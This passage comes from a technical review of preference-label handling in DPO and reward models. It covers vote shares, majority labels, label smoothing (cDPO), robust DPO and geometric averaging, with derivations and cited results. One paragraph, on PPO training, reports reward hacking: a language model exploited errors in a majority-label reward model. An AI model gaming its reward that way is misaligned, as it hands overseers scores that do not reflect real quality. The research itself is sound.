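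Another problem is that Reddit readers vote on each comment separately rather than choosing between two. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one. Someone can upvote both comments or see only one of them, and a comment that appears early or high on the page has more chances to collect votes. So scores of 101 and 9 don't mean that 92 percent of readers preferred the first comment. Cho and colleagues also observe that engaging but less helpful comments often get many upvotes. Their experiments provide evidence that graded labels can stabilise DPO, but little evidence about how to treat a panel of three raters.

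### Majority labels, shares and single votes

With a real panel, developers can train on the majority label, on the vote share, or on each vote as a separate example. Since the loss is linear in the label, the last two differ only in how they weight the pairs. Training on separate votes gives a pair with five raters 5/3 the weight of a pair with three, whereas training on shares weights them equally. The extra weight is reasonable if the number of raters is unrelated to the pair, since more votes carry more information. But if developers collect extra votes on disputed pairs, those pairs will influence training disproportionately.

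Majority labels have a different target. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs with p* = 0.8 and the model cannot tell them apart, so it learns their average label. The table shows that average, with the corresponding gap in brackets.

| Raters per pair | Raw share | Majority label | Beta estimate, c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.90 (2.15) | 0.68 (0.75) |
| 5 | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.94 (2.79) | 0.71 (0.92) |
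| 9 | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.98 (3.91) | 0.75 (1.07) |

Majority labels exaggerate the preference, and adding raters makes this worse. The Beta estimate understates the preference but improves with more raters. Raw shares are correct on average, even though more than half of the three-rater panels produce a label of 0 or 1, because the model averages over panels that gave different labels.

Imaginary votes help most when the model can memorise individual pairs, because without them a single unanimous panel would push the gap for its pair toward infinity. They can hurt when the model generalises across similar pairs, because the model already smooths the votes and the prior adds a bias toward 0.5. This bias exists even if the prior is right, since the Beta estimate is then correct on average over all pairs with the same vote count, but not over all pairs with the same p*. Large language models probably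 do some of both, and they have less room to memorise in one or two passes through the data than in many.

### The cost of majority labels

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compared fitting a logistic regression to all the votes on n items with fitting it to one majority label per item. In their model, each item has a list of features x, and each of m raters independently labels it 1 with probability σ(θ*·x), where θ* is a vector of unknown weights. A Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards has the same form if x is the difference between the two responses' features.

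Both methods recover the direction of θ*, which determines which label is more likely. The variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/m with all the votes, but only as 1/√m with majority labels. Majority labels are less efficient because an item helps to locate the boundary between the labels only if its label is uncertain. The majority label of m raters is almost certain unless each rater's probability of choosing a given label is within about 1/√m of one half, so the fraction of items that remain informative is only about 1/√m.

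The length of θ* determines how confident the predictions are. Using all the votes recovers this length, but using majority labels stretches it by a factor that grows as √m. This is the exaggeration in the table above, for items of varying difficulty. One cannot correct the stretch afterwards from the majority labels alone because, as Cheng and colleagues prove, different weights, numbers of raters and response curves can produce exactly the same majority data.

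How much worse majority labels do than individual votes depends on the items. If most items are close to coin flips, majority labels do almost as well. If most are easy, majority voting tends to make the data perfectly separable, so the regression becomes unstable or, as with the infinite gap above, has no finite solution.

Majority labels can do better than the full set of votes when the sigmoid is the wrong curve. The variance from using all the votes then stops falling as m grows, while the variance from majority labels continues to fall as 1/√m. With many raters, majority labels are informative only near the boundary, where any smooth curve is almost a straight line, so the curve's shape elsewhere matters little. This is a serious advantage because the Bradley–Terry model is at best an approximation, but it applies to ranking, and the predictions remain overconfident. The analysis also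 assumes that all raters share the same θ* and differ only in reliability. Its rates describe large panels, and with three to five raters the constants could matter more.

Cheng and colleagues got better results from individual votes in their experiments. The BlueBirds dataset has 108 photographs of two similar species, with 39 labels each. Both methods became more accurate with more raters, but using every vote gave more accurate and better-calibrated predictions. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image, the methods differed little over the whole dataset because raters were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the images. Using every vote did better when the researchers kept only the 441 images with at most 90 percent agreement. These image tasks have a correct answer, so the raters' disagreements are mostly mistakes, which is less true of preferences.

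### Delivering one vote at a time

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found single votes better than shares in an experiment with 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes drawn per CIFAR-10H image. They trained a small network either on the shares or on one vote per image in each pass, chosen by cycling through the votes or at random. They scored the predictions by their average negative log-probability under the full human distribution, where lower is better. With five votes, shares scored 0.586, cycling 0.565 and random draws 0.560. With 50 votes, shares scored 0.563, cycling 0.524 and random draws 0.529.

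Single votes did best at every panel size, but the evidence is modest. Each setting had only five training runs, and no individual comparison remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The advantage was also no smaller at 50 votes than at five, though it would be expected to shrink if it came from a shortage of votes. With the full distributions, random draws and soft labels were nearly tied, at 0.505 and 0.510, while majority labels scored 0.728.

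The expected loss is the same either way, so the likely mechanism is noise. For a preference pair, replacing q with a random vote adds variance q(1 − q) to the slope of the loss with respect to h. This variance is zero when raters are unanimous and largest when they split evenly. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that training on random votes ended in flatter regions, where small changes in the parameters affect the loss less. The largest curvature was 105, compared with 242 for soft labels. Such noise may keep a network from fitting chance variation in a small panel's votes.

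This probably doesn't carry over to typical preference training. Their networks made 200 passes through 8,000 images, so training eventually used all of each image's votes. Keeping the same random label for 50 passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669. Cho and colleagues made only one pass through their preference data, where training on one vote per pair would discard the other votes, while training on the vote share uses them all.

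### Why finer labels can help

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result about graded labels. Let Z be the recorded label, which may be a vote, a share or a grade such as 0.75. Their one condition is that Z is unbiased for every pair:

E[Z] = p*

Because the loss is linear in the label, any two labelling schemes that meet this condition have the same expected loss for every reward model. They would lead to the same result with unlimited data, but their labels can scatter around p* by different amounts. For a pair with p* = 0.8, a single vote is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.16. A rater who can also answer "same", recorded as 0.5, could meet the condition by answering 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The variance is then 0.06, close to the variance of 0.053 for the vote share from three independent votes.

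The theorem is about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise. Give each of n training pairs a random sign ε, +1 or −1 with equal chance. The complexity is

R = (1/n) E[ max over reward models r of Σ εᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ, r) ]

where ℓ(Zᵢ, r) is the loss of model r on pair i, and the average is over both the signs and the data. R is large if, for most patterns of signs, some model in the class has high losses on the pairs marked +1 and low losses on the others. Standard upper bounds on the difference between training loss and loss on new data grow with R.

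Finer labels cannot raise R because the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. A fine label can be rounded at random to a coarser one without changing its average. A label of 0.75, for example, becomes 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise. By linearity, the loss on the fine label is the average of the losses on its rounded versions. With coarse labels, the maximum is taken separately for each rounding, so a different model can attain it each time, whereas with the fine label it is taken once, after averaging. Every unbiased scheme can be rounded to single votes in this way, and the argument also covers DPO.

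A vote share qualifies if the raters are a random sample of the population, because picking one of its votes at random is this kind of rounding. Majority labels and the Beta estimate don't qualify, because their averages in the example above are 0.90 and 0.68. The condition also fails if the raters share a bias. The theorem compares equal numbers of pairs, so it doesn't show whether it is better to collect three votes on each of 1,000 pairs or one vote on each of 3,000. The rates derived by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two options are about equally good for ranking if the response curve is right, and that more pairs are better if it is wrong.

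Liu and colleagues tested the prediction with simulated labels. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to assign a probability to each of about 80,000 pairs in a public dataset, and treated that probability as p*. They then generated unbiased labels with two, three or five levels from these probabilities. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times for each kind of label, and measured accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

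| Label | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The gains on held-out data are about the size of the variation between runs, but the gains on RewardBench are much larger. Most of the improvement comes from adding a single middle option, which is encouraging for data collection because a "same" button costs much less than extra raters.

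Still, the simulation is a best case. Its labels are unbiased by construction, while human grades may be biased. The reward model that supplied the probabilities also ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so finer labels passed on more of the judgment of a model that was already good at the test. The experiment also doesn't compare soft labels with a majority vote, because the two-level label was one random draw per pair.

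Their separate test of ties, with 32,768 pairs in each run, had more mixed results. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2 to 84.9 percent but left Llama's at about 77 percent. The effect on confidence was far larger. Gemma's cross-entropy against the simulated probabilities fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with them, and Llama's from 1.04 to 0.33. When every pair was a tie, the models learned nothing useful.

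### Tests with real panels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* provides the most direct recent comparison on human votes. It includes Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares and on majority labels as baselines for its own method. With Llama 3.2 3B as the starting model, neither kind of label consistently produced the more accurate reward model. After training on MultiPref, the majority-label model scored higher on RewardBench (75.9 percent to 71.7), but the vote-share model scored higher on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3 to 57.1). After training on HelpSteer3, the vote-share model scored higher on both RewardBench (79.4 to 77.7) and PPE-P (60.9 to 60.3).

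Shares had a clearer advantage in the quality of the predicted probabilities on PPE-P. After training on MultiPref, the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probability, was 0.236 for shares and 0.295 for majority labels. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so the majority-label model's confidence made its score worse. But on RewardBench, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels had the better Brier score as well, 0.194 against 0.209. That may be because most RewardBench pairs have a clear right answer, which favors confident predictions.

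The reward models also differed when used to train a language model. The researchers used the MultiPref reward models to optimise Llama 3.2 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored its answers with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. The scores soon fell under the majority-label reward model, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking, meaning that the language model exploited errors in the reward. The scores did not show the same quick decline under the share-based model. The two reward models performed about equally well when used only to pick the best of several answers. Large margins may therefore be most harmful when a language model is trained against them for many steps. However, this evidence relies on another model's scores rather than human judgments.

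How the researchers prepared the votes limits what the comparison can show. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs with an even split, which are the pairs where a forced winner would be most misleading. They also used raw shares, so unanimous panels still produced hard labels and the comparison doesn't test imaginary votes. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each MultiPref panel consists of two experts with a relevant graduate degree and two crowdworkers, and about 26 percent of the individual answers are ties. The panels are therefore not simple random samples, and a plain share gives the experts and the crowdworkers equal weight.

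Evidence from outside preference training points to a trade-off in using vote shares. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers label each one as sexist or not. They trained classifiers on majority labels, vote shares and each rater's labels separately. Training on shares left overall classification performance about the same, but it brought predictions closer to the raters' votes on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also could not reliably identify which comments were contested. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reward models trained on every vote.

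## How do label smoothing, conservative DPO and robust DPO compare with per-pair targets?

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which leaves no votes to turn into a share. Label smoothing is the simplest way to soften such labels. It replaces every 1 by 1 − ε and every 0 by ε, with one value of ε for the whole dataset. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, applied this to DPO in a 2023 note on noisy preferences and called the result conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, restate its loss as

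L = (1 − ε) ℓ(h) + ε ℓ(−h)

where ℓ(h) = −log σ(h) is the ordinary DPO loss and h is the implied reward gap in favor of the recorded winner. This is the soft-target loss with q = 1 − ε, so the best gap is log((1 − ε)/ε). That is 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

cDPO uses the same formula as a vote-share target, but with the same ε for every pair. Suppose five raters compare each pair and the dataset stores only the winner. At ε = 0.1, cDPO sets a target gap of 2.20 whether the vote was 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. If the dataset kept the vote counts, adding one imaginary vote to each side would give target gaps of 1.79, 0.92 and 0.29.

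If each pair has just one vote, per-pair targets are equivalent to label smoothing. With c imaginary votes per side, the estimate for every winner is (1 + c)/(1 + 2c), which corresponds to ε = c/(1 + 2c). Setting c = 1 gives ε = 1/3, and c = 1/8 gives ε = 0.1. cDPO uses the same ε for every pair, so it is sensible when nothing distinguishes one pair's label from another's, but it wastes any information that does.

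Some papers, including *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, also use "cDPO" for DPO with a separate soft target for each pair. Here it always means DPO with a single ε for all pairs.

### What random flips do to a preference

The usual reason for smoothing is that some labels are wrong. In the standard noise model, each label flips with probability ε, whatever the prompt and the responses. If a share p* of the population prefers response 1, the frequency with which the data record it as the winner is

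s = (1 − ε)p* + ε(1 − p*) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p* − 0.5)

For p* = 0.9 and a flip rate of ε = 0.1, s = 0.82. As long as ε is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so s stays on the same side of 0.5 as p*. The response that most people prefer still wins most of its recorded comparisons, but by a smaller margin. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 they favor the response that fewer people prefer.

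Plain DPO fits the recorded frequency if it sees enough labels for the pair, or for pairs the model can't distinguish. Its gap is logit(0.82) = 1.52, but the correct gap is 2.20. If a developer responds to the flips by smoothing with ε = 0.1, the average label falls again, to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.756, and the gap falls to 1.13. On average, smoothing has the same effect as adding more flips.

### A correction in the opposite direction

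Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO, or rDPO, to undo the flips. Its loss is

L = [(1 − ε) ℓ(h) − ε ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term now has a minus sign. Because ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h, both losses reduce to the DPO loss plus a term proportional to the gap:

cDPO: ℓ(h) + εh

rDPO: ℓ(h) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] h

At ε = 0.1, cDPO adds 0.1 to the DPO loss for each unit of gap, and rDPO subtracts 0.125. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, equivalently, cDPO's gradient always pushes less hard toward the recorded winner than DPO's, and rDPO's always pushes harder. rDPO therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction when the label is wrong, but the stronger push helps on average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

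The rDPO correction is exact on average over label flips. If response 1 truly won a comparison, the label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and the numerator of the rDPO loss is then (1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h). The label is flipped with probability ε, and the numerator is then (1 − ε)ℓ(−h) − εℓ(h). In the average, the ℓ(−h) terms cancel and (1 − 2ε)ℓ(h) remains. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the DPO loss on the clean label, for any model.

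Expressed as soft targets, rDPO's labels fall outside the range from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.1, a recorded win counts as 1.125 and a recorded loss as −0.125. With 82 percent wins, these average exactly 0.9. Unlike smoothed labels, they therefore meet the condition E[Z] = p* from the theorem of Liu and colleagues. But their variance is 0.23, compared with 0.09 for a single clean vote.

The table shows the gaps that each loss fits when 10 percent of the labels are flipped, ε is set correctly and labels are plentiful.

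| p* | Recorded frequency | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 2.11 | 1.47 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | infinite |

Flips reduce the DPO gap most for strong preferences, by more than half at p* = 0.99 compared with a fifth at p* = 0.6. For weak preferences, they multiply the gap by roughly a constant, 1 − 2ε, which a developer could also produce or cancel by changing β. On these pairs, cDPO at ε = 0.1 moves the model about as far as DPO with β raised by a quarter.

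By Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to correct for flipped labels as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 10 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

### Unbiasedness costs the bound

The last row of the table points to a more serious problem. Consider a pair with a single label. Under DPO, the loss and its slope both approach zero as h grows. Under rDPO at ε = 0.1, the loss is ℓ(h) − 0.125h, which is 0.69 at h = 0, −0.48 at h = 4, −1.25 at h = 10 and −12.5 at h = 100. This loss has no lower limit, and its slope never gets closer to zero than −0.125. If gradient descent acted directly on h, h would eventually grow in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to the logarithm of that number as under DPO.

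Collecting several votes per pair doesn't always help rDPO. If a share s of the recorded votes favors response 1, rDPO's effective label is (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With five raters and ε = 0.1, a 3–2 vote gives a label of 0.625 and a gap of 0.51, and a 4–1 vote gives 0.875 and a gap of 1.95. A 5–0 vote gives 1.125, so no finite gap minimises the loss. The correction works when the model has to average over many labels that include some recorded losses, but fails when the model can memorise each pair.

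Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantees by assuming that the model's parameters and outputs stay within fixed limits, which caps the implied reward gap. Their error bound contains a factor 1/γ, where γ is the lowest slope of the sigmoid over the permitted gaps. This factor is about 11 if the cap is 2.2 and about 22,000 if it is 10, so the bound is useful only when something else already keeps the gaps small.

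rDPO is also sensitive to the choice of ε. In the example with p* = 0.9 and 10 percent flips, assuming 5 percent gives a gap of 1.78, which is still closer to the truth than DPO's. Assuming 20 percent gives an effective label of 1.03 and no finite gap at all. A wrong ε in cDPO changes the gap but can't make it infinite. The recorded frequency doesn't reveal the right value either, since 0.82 could equally come from a population that splits 82 to 18 and raters who never slip. And if 90 percent of people prefer a response and every label is accurate, rDPO with ε = 0.1 treats the whole minority as mistakes and sets the label to exactly 1.

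There is a third option, which Chowdhury and colleagues use as their starting point. It applies the flips to the model's prediction and leaves the label alone:

L = −log[(1 − ε) σ(h) + ε σ(−h)]

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 adjustment for careless raters is this loss with ε = 0.05. With ε = 0.1 and enough labels, this loss also recovers the correct gap of 2.20 in the running example, because the adjusted prediction equals 0.82 exactly when σ(h) = 0.9. At that ε, the loss can't fall below 0.105, however large the gap. It also gives little weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. When the recorded winner trails by 4, the slope of the loss is −0.12, compared with −0.88 under cDPO, −0.98 under DPO and −1.11 under rDPO.

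Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that this loss, averaged over random flips, differs from the clean DPO loss, but its minimum is still in the right place. Its real drawbacks are that it is not convex and that the best gap for a pair with one label is still infinite, as under DPO. They did not include this loss in their experiments.

### Why smoothing can still help

In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) study classification in general. They confirm that smoothing is equivalent to injecting symmetric label noise, but also relate it to a family of loss corrections from the literature on noisy labels. rDPO belongs to that family, and the algebra above shows how it relates to smoothing: substituting −ε/(1 − 2ε) for ε in the cDPO loss gives the rDPO loss. In their experiments, smoothing was competitive with loss correction even though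 it works in the opposite direction.

This is probably because the two methods address different problems. With unlimited data, the only error is the shrinkage caused by flips, and rDPO removes it. With limited data, a large network can memorise the wrong labels, and smoothing limits the damage by preventing overconfidence on any one example. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, a flipped label can pull its pair to a gap of at most 2.20 in the wrong direction, while DPO and rDPO put no limit on this pull.

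Smoothing also does little harm to classification accuracy, which depends only on which label is more probable. Symmetric smoothing below 50 percent doesn't change which label that is. In DPO, the size of the gap between the two probabilities determines how far the language model moves from the reference model. The result therefore applies more readily to ranking responses with a reward model than to training a language model directly.

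*To Smooth or Not?* (2022) reports that label smoothing loses its advantage at high noise rates, where the labels are already close to uniform. With 40 percent flips, a preference of 0.9 appears in the data as 0.58, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 lowers that to 0.516. The log-odds fall from 0.32 to 0.06, so hardly any signal is left. *ROPO* (2024) cites estimates of 20 to 40 percent noise in preference data, but these count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so they shouldn't be read as flip rates or as evidence that rates this high are common.

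There is even less reason to smooth a vote share from a representative panel, because the share is already correct on average and smoothing only adds a bias of ε(1 − 2p*) toward 0.5. At ε = 0.1, a share of 0.8 becomes 0.74 and its gap drops from 1.39 to 1.05. If the panel is small, some shrinkage may be worthwhile, but imaginary votes work better because their influence fades as real votes accumulate. After 100 unanimous votes, adding one imaginary vote per side gives a gap of 4.62, while smoothing with ε = 0.1 still limits it to 2.20. If the raters also make random slips, their share is already too close to 0.5, and smoothing moves it even closer.

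### Smoothing by confidence

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, propose a method between a single ε and a separate target for each pair. They ask how much smoothing brings the gradient from one label closest, on average, to the gradient that the true preference probability would give. Since the slope of the loss is σ(h) minus the label, this amounts to choosing ε so that the smoothed label is as close as possible to p*. More smoothing makes the label less random but more biased. For squared error, the best compromise is

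ε = 2p*(1 − p*)

This is 0.5 for an evenly split pair, 0.18 for p* = 0.9 and 0 for a unanimous preference.

The result overstates the case for smoothing because it applies to one label at a time. Across a batch, random errors partly cancel, but the bias from smoothing doesn't. If eight independent pairs have p* = 0.9 and affect the model in the same way, the same calculation gives a best ε of 0.03 for their average. With 64 pairs, it gives 0.004. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is difficult to extend to larger batches.

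Because p* is unknown, their algorithm bins pairs by the model's implied preference σ(h) and calculates the fraction of recorded labels in each bin that contradict the model's prediction. That fraction, combined with a starting value and kept below 0.5, becomes the ε for every pair in the bin. If labels contradict the model 30 percent of the time when it is about 70 percent confident, the algorithm smooths all those labels by 0.3. This requires no extra raters or passes through the model.

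The method distinguishes clear pairs from close ones but keeps the bias of ordinary smoothing. Huang and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the predicted preference settles at p*² + (1 − p*)². For p* = 0.9 that is 0.82, the same as if 10 percent of the labels had been randomly flipped, although here every label may be correct. This happens because the algorithm uses the minority's share as a flip rate on labels that already include the minority's votes. Using the vote share as the target would give 0.9.

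It also has no fixed cap, so unanimous preferences can still have unlimited gaps, because the smoothing disappears in any bin where the labels never contradict the model. The counts of contradictions are a fair test during the first pass through the data, because the algorithm records the model's prediction for each pair before training on it. On later passes the model may have memorised the labels, which would lower the counts and weaken the smoothing when it is most needed.

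Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B, on data from UltraFeedback and Orca. Their method's answers beat those of the DPO baseline when judged by GPT-4 and by ArmoRM, a reward model. On Zephyr, their method also won when they varied the baseline's constant smoothing value, ε, and started their own method from the same value. This suggests that varying ε with confidence is better than keeping it fixed. They had no vote counts, so the experiments don't compare their method with measured vote shares.

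### rDPO's original experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue the opening of a movie review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They selected 10,000 training pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and flipped 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss), 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

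This setup suits rDPO unusually well. The classifier determines the winner, so p* is effectively 1 and every disagreement in the data is an error. With 40 percent flips, the target gap is 0.41 for DPO, 0.08 for cDPO and infinite for rDPO. The reported score also rewards moving as far as possible toward positive reviews, with no penalty for drifting from the reference model. At 16 pairs per step, training covered the data only 1.6 times, so rDPO's gaps had little time to grow.

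Smoothing lowered the score in DPO but raised it in the older two-stage method, which trains a separate reward model on the noisy labels and then optimises the language model with PPO. Under that method, the average reward was 0.78 with ordinary labels, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. The reported standard deviations describe the spread across generated reviews, not across training runs, so it is hard to say whether this difference between the methods would hold if training were repeated.

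Their second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where the flip rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε for rDPO, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for cDPO. They then measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. With GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 24.3 percent for rDPO, 22.2 for DPO and 18.3 for cDPO. With Llama 2 7B, it was 51.2, 45.8 and 39.2, respectively. The order is the same for both models and fits the theory, but rDPO had the advantage of a tuned ε, and its lead over DPO on GPT-2 is small.

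### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed how random flips affect ordinary DPO, IPO and SLiC, with no correction for the flips, after a limited number of training steps. The error rate is how often the trained model ranks the wrong response higher on a new pair. Their analysis assumes that the network represents prompts as points in two clusters on a sphere, and that the clusters have opposite preferred responses. If the clusters are tight and well separated, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate ε comes within a small distance of one half, and that distance shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N training pairs. For less concentrated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the analysis of rDPO.

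Their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B agree with this. The model learned to classify statements by whether they fit a described behavior, with labels flipped at rates from 0 to 50 percent. Accuracy stayed high at much higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions", and the model's internal representations of the two classes were further apart for the first behavior. The instruction-tuned version separated the classes better and was more robust, while a 3B model was less robust. Results were similar when labels were more random on close pairs than on clear ones, which is more realistic than uniform flips.

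The analysis supports the earlier point that label flip rates below 50 percent leave the order of a pair intact. It tests only order, so a model could pass even if the gaps between answers were much too small. The tasks are also far simpler than comparing two long answers. Im and Li leave noise-robust versions of DPO to future work.

A broader benchmark is less favorable to both modified losses. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compared plain DPO with cDPO, rDPO, several other methods and their own, which estimates whether each label is right, flipped or a tie. They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one pass and used a reward model to compare the answers. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO in percent, so 50 means no difference.

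| Model and loss | Ultra-Feedback | Alpaca-Eval | Alpaca-Eval 2 | MT-Bench | Vicuna | Evol-Instruct | HH-RLHF | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, cDPO | 46.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 55.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 39.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, rDPO | 50.4 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.6 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, cDPO | 49.2 | 48.6 | 45.4 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
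| Phi-2 2.7B, rDPO | 47.5 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, cDPO | 48.6 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rDPO | 47.3 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 46.2 | 43.4 | 48.3 |

cDPO is below 50 in 18 of 21 comparisons and rDPO in 14. For cDPO this looks like a consistent loss, but the 21 results come from only three trained models. In a separate check, Cho, Ahn and Yun compared DPO models from three random seeds with a fixed DPO model, and these averaged 47.6 on AlpacaEval 2, 46.9 on UltraFeedback and 41.3 on Vicuna. A deficit of about four points is therefore within the range that a new seed can produce. The safer reading is that constant smoothing brought no visible benefit on this data.

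The runs may not have tested cDPO's cap, because they used β = 0.01. At that β, a gap of 2.20 requires a log-ratio difference of 220, which many pairs may not have come close to in one pass. *PLC-DPO* also doesn't give the value of ε for cDPO.

The rDPO rows are harder to interpret because it is unclear which method they represent. For "rDPO", the experimental setup cites a paper by Park and colleagues on separating length from quality in DPO, rather than Chowdhury and colleagues, and it gives no value for the flip rate ε. In a test with deliberately flipped labels, the 1.5B "rDPO" model's win rate on the Vicuna prompts against DPO trained on clean data fell from 49.4 percent with 5 percent flips to 26.9 percent with 30 percent flips, the lowest of the six methods tested at that level. The win rate should have fallen less if the loss was built to cancel random flips and its ε was right. Either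 the runs used the length-control method or the correction was badly tuned, so these results are weak evidence against the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed.

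## Should a soft label set the target, the weight or the margin?

Vote shares and smoothed labels both act as targets, which means that they fix the implied preference at which training stops widening a pair's gap. But q can also enter the loss as a weight, which scales how hard the pair pushes on the model, or as a margin, a lead that the winner should have over the loser. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out all three for reward models. Written for DPO, with response 1 as the likelier winner and q therefore at least 0.5, the losses are

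target: −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h)

weight: −w log σ(h)

margin: −log σ(h − Δ)

The weight w and the margin Δ both grow with q. Meta's Llama 2 team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for comparisons graded from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better".

Only the target loss has a finite best gap, logit(q). The weighted loss is the DPO loss times a constant, so a larger gap always lowers it. The margin loss is the DPO loss shifted by Δ. Its slope at h = Δ is −0.5, the same as DPO's at h = 0, and it stays negative beyond that, so training keeps widening the gap after it reaches Δ. Once the gap is well past Δ, the margin loss is approximately e^Δ times the DPO loss, so a margin of 1.39 acts like a weight of 4.

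Weights and margins have different effects when labels conflict. Suppose a model can't distinguish between many pairs, and the same kind of response wins in 80 percent of them. Plain DPO fits a gap of 1.39. Giving all these pairs the same weight doesn't change that gap, but giving them all a margin of 1 raises it to 2.15, which implies a preference of 0.90 rather than 0.80.

Weights matter when pairs compete for the same parameters, because a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the pair. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO increased the average reward. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair, DPO ranked the best response last. So a weight based on q can improve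 or worsen the order a model learns.

### Geometric averaging

In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues propose a loss that resembles a weight. They replace the winner's probability with a geometric average of the two responses' probabilities, π(y₁)^q π(y₂)^(1−q), and swap the exponents for the loser. They do the same for the reference model and ignore the constants that would make the averages proper distributions. Taking logarithms, the difference between the averaged winner and the averaged loser is

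[q log π(y₁) + (1 − q) log π(y₂)] − [(1 − q) log π(y₁) + q log π(y₂)] = (2q − 1)[log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)]

So the implied reward gap shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1, and the loss becomes

L = −log σ((2q − 1)h)

The size of its slope with respect to h is

(2q − 1)[1 − σ((2q − 1)h)]

Geometric averaging is ordinary DPO at q = 1, and at q = 0.5 the pair has no effect. When the gap h is 0, the slope is q − 0.5, the same as under a soft target. The two losses differ only once training is under way. The soft target's push reaches zero at h = logit(q) and then reverses, while geometric averaging keeps pushing in the same direction, so for every q above 0.5 its loss keeps falling however large h gets.

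The factor of 2q − 1 scales the push that widens the gap, as a weight would, but it also appears inside the sigmoid, where it delays the point at which the push fades. The table shows the gap for a pair with q = 0.8 if gradient descent took small steps directly on h. The columns give the amount of training, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Use of q | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
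| None (plain DPO) | 2.18 | 4.57 | 6.90 |
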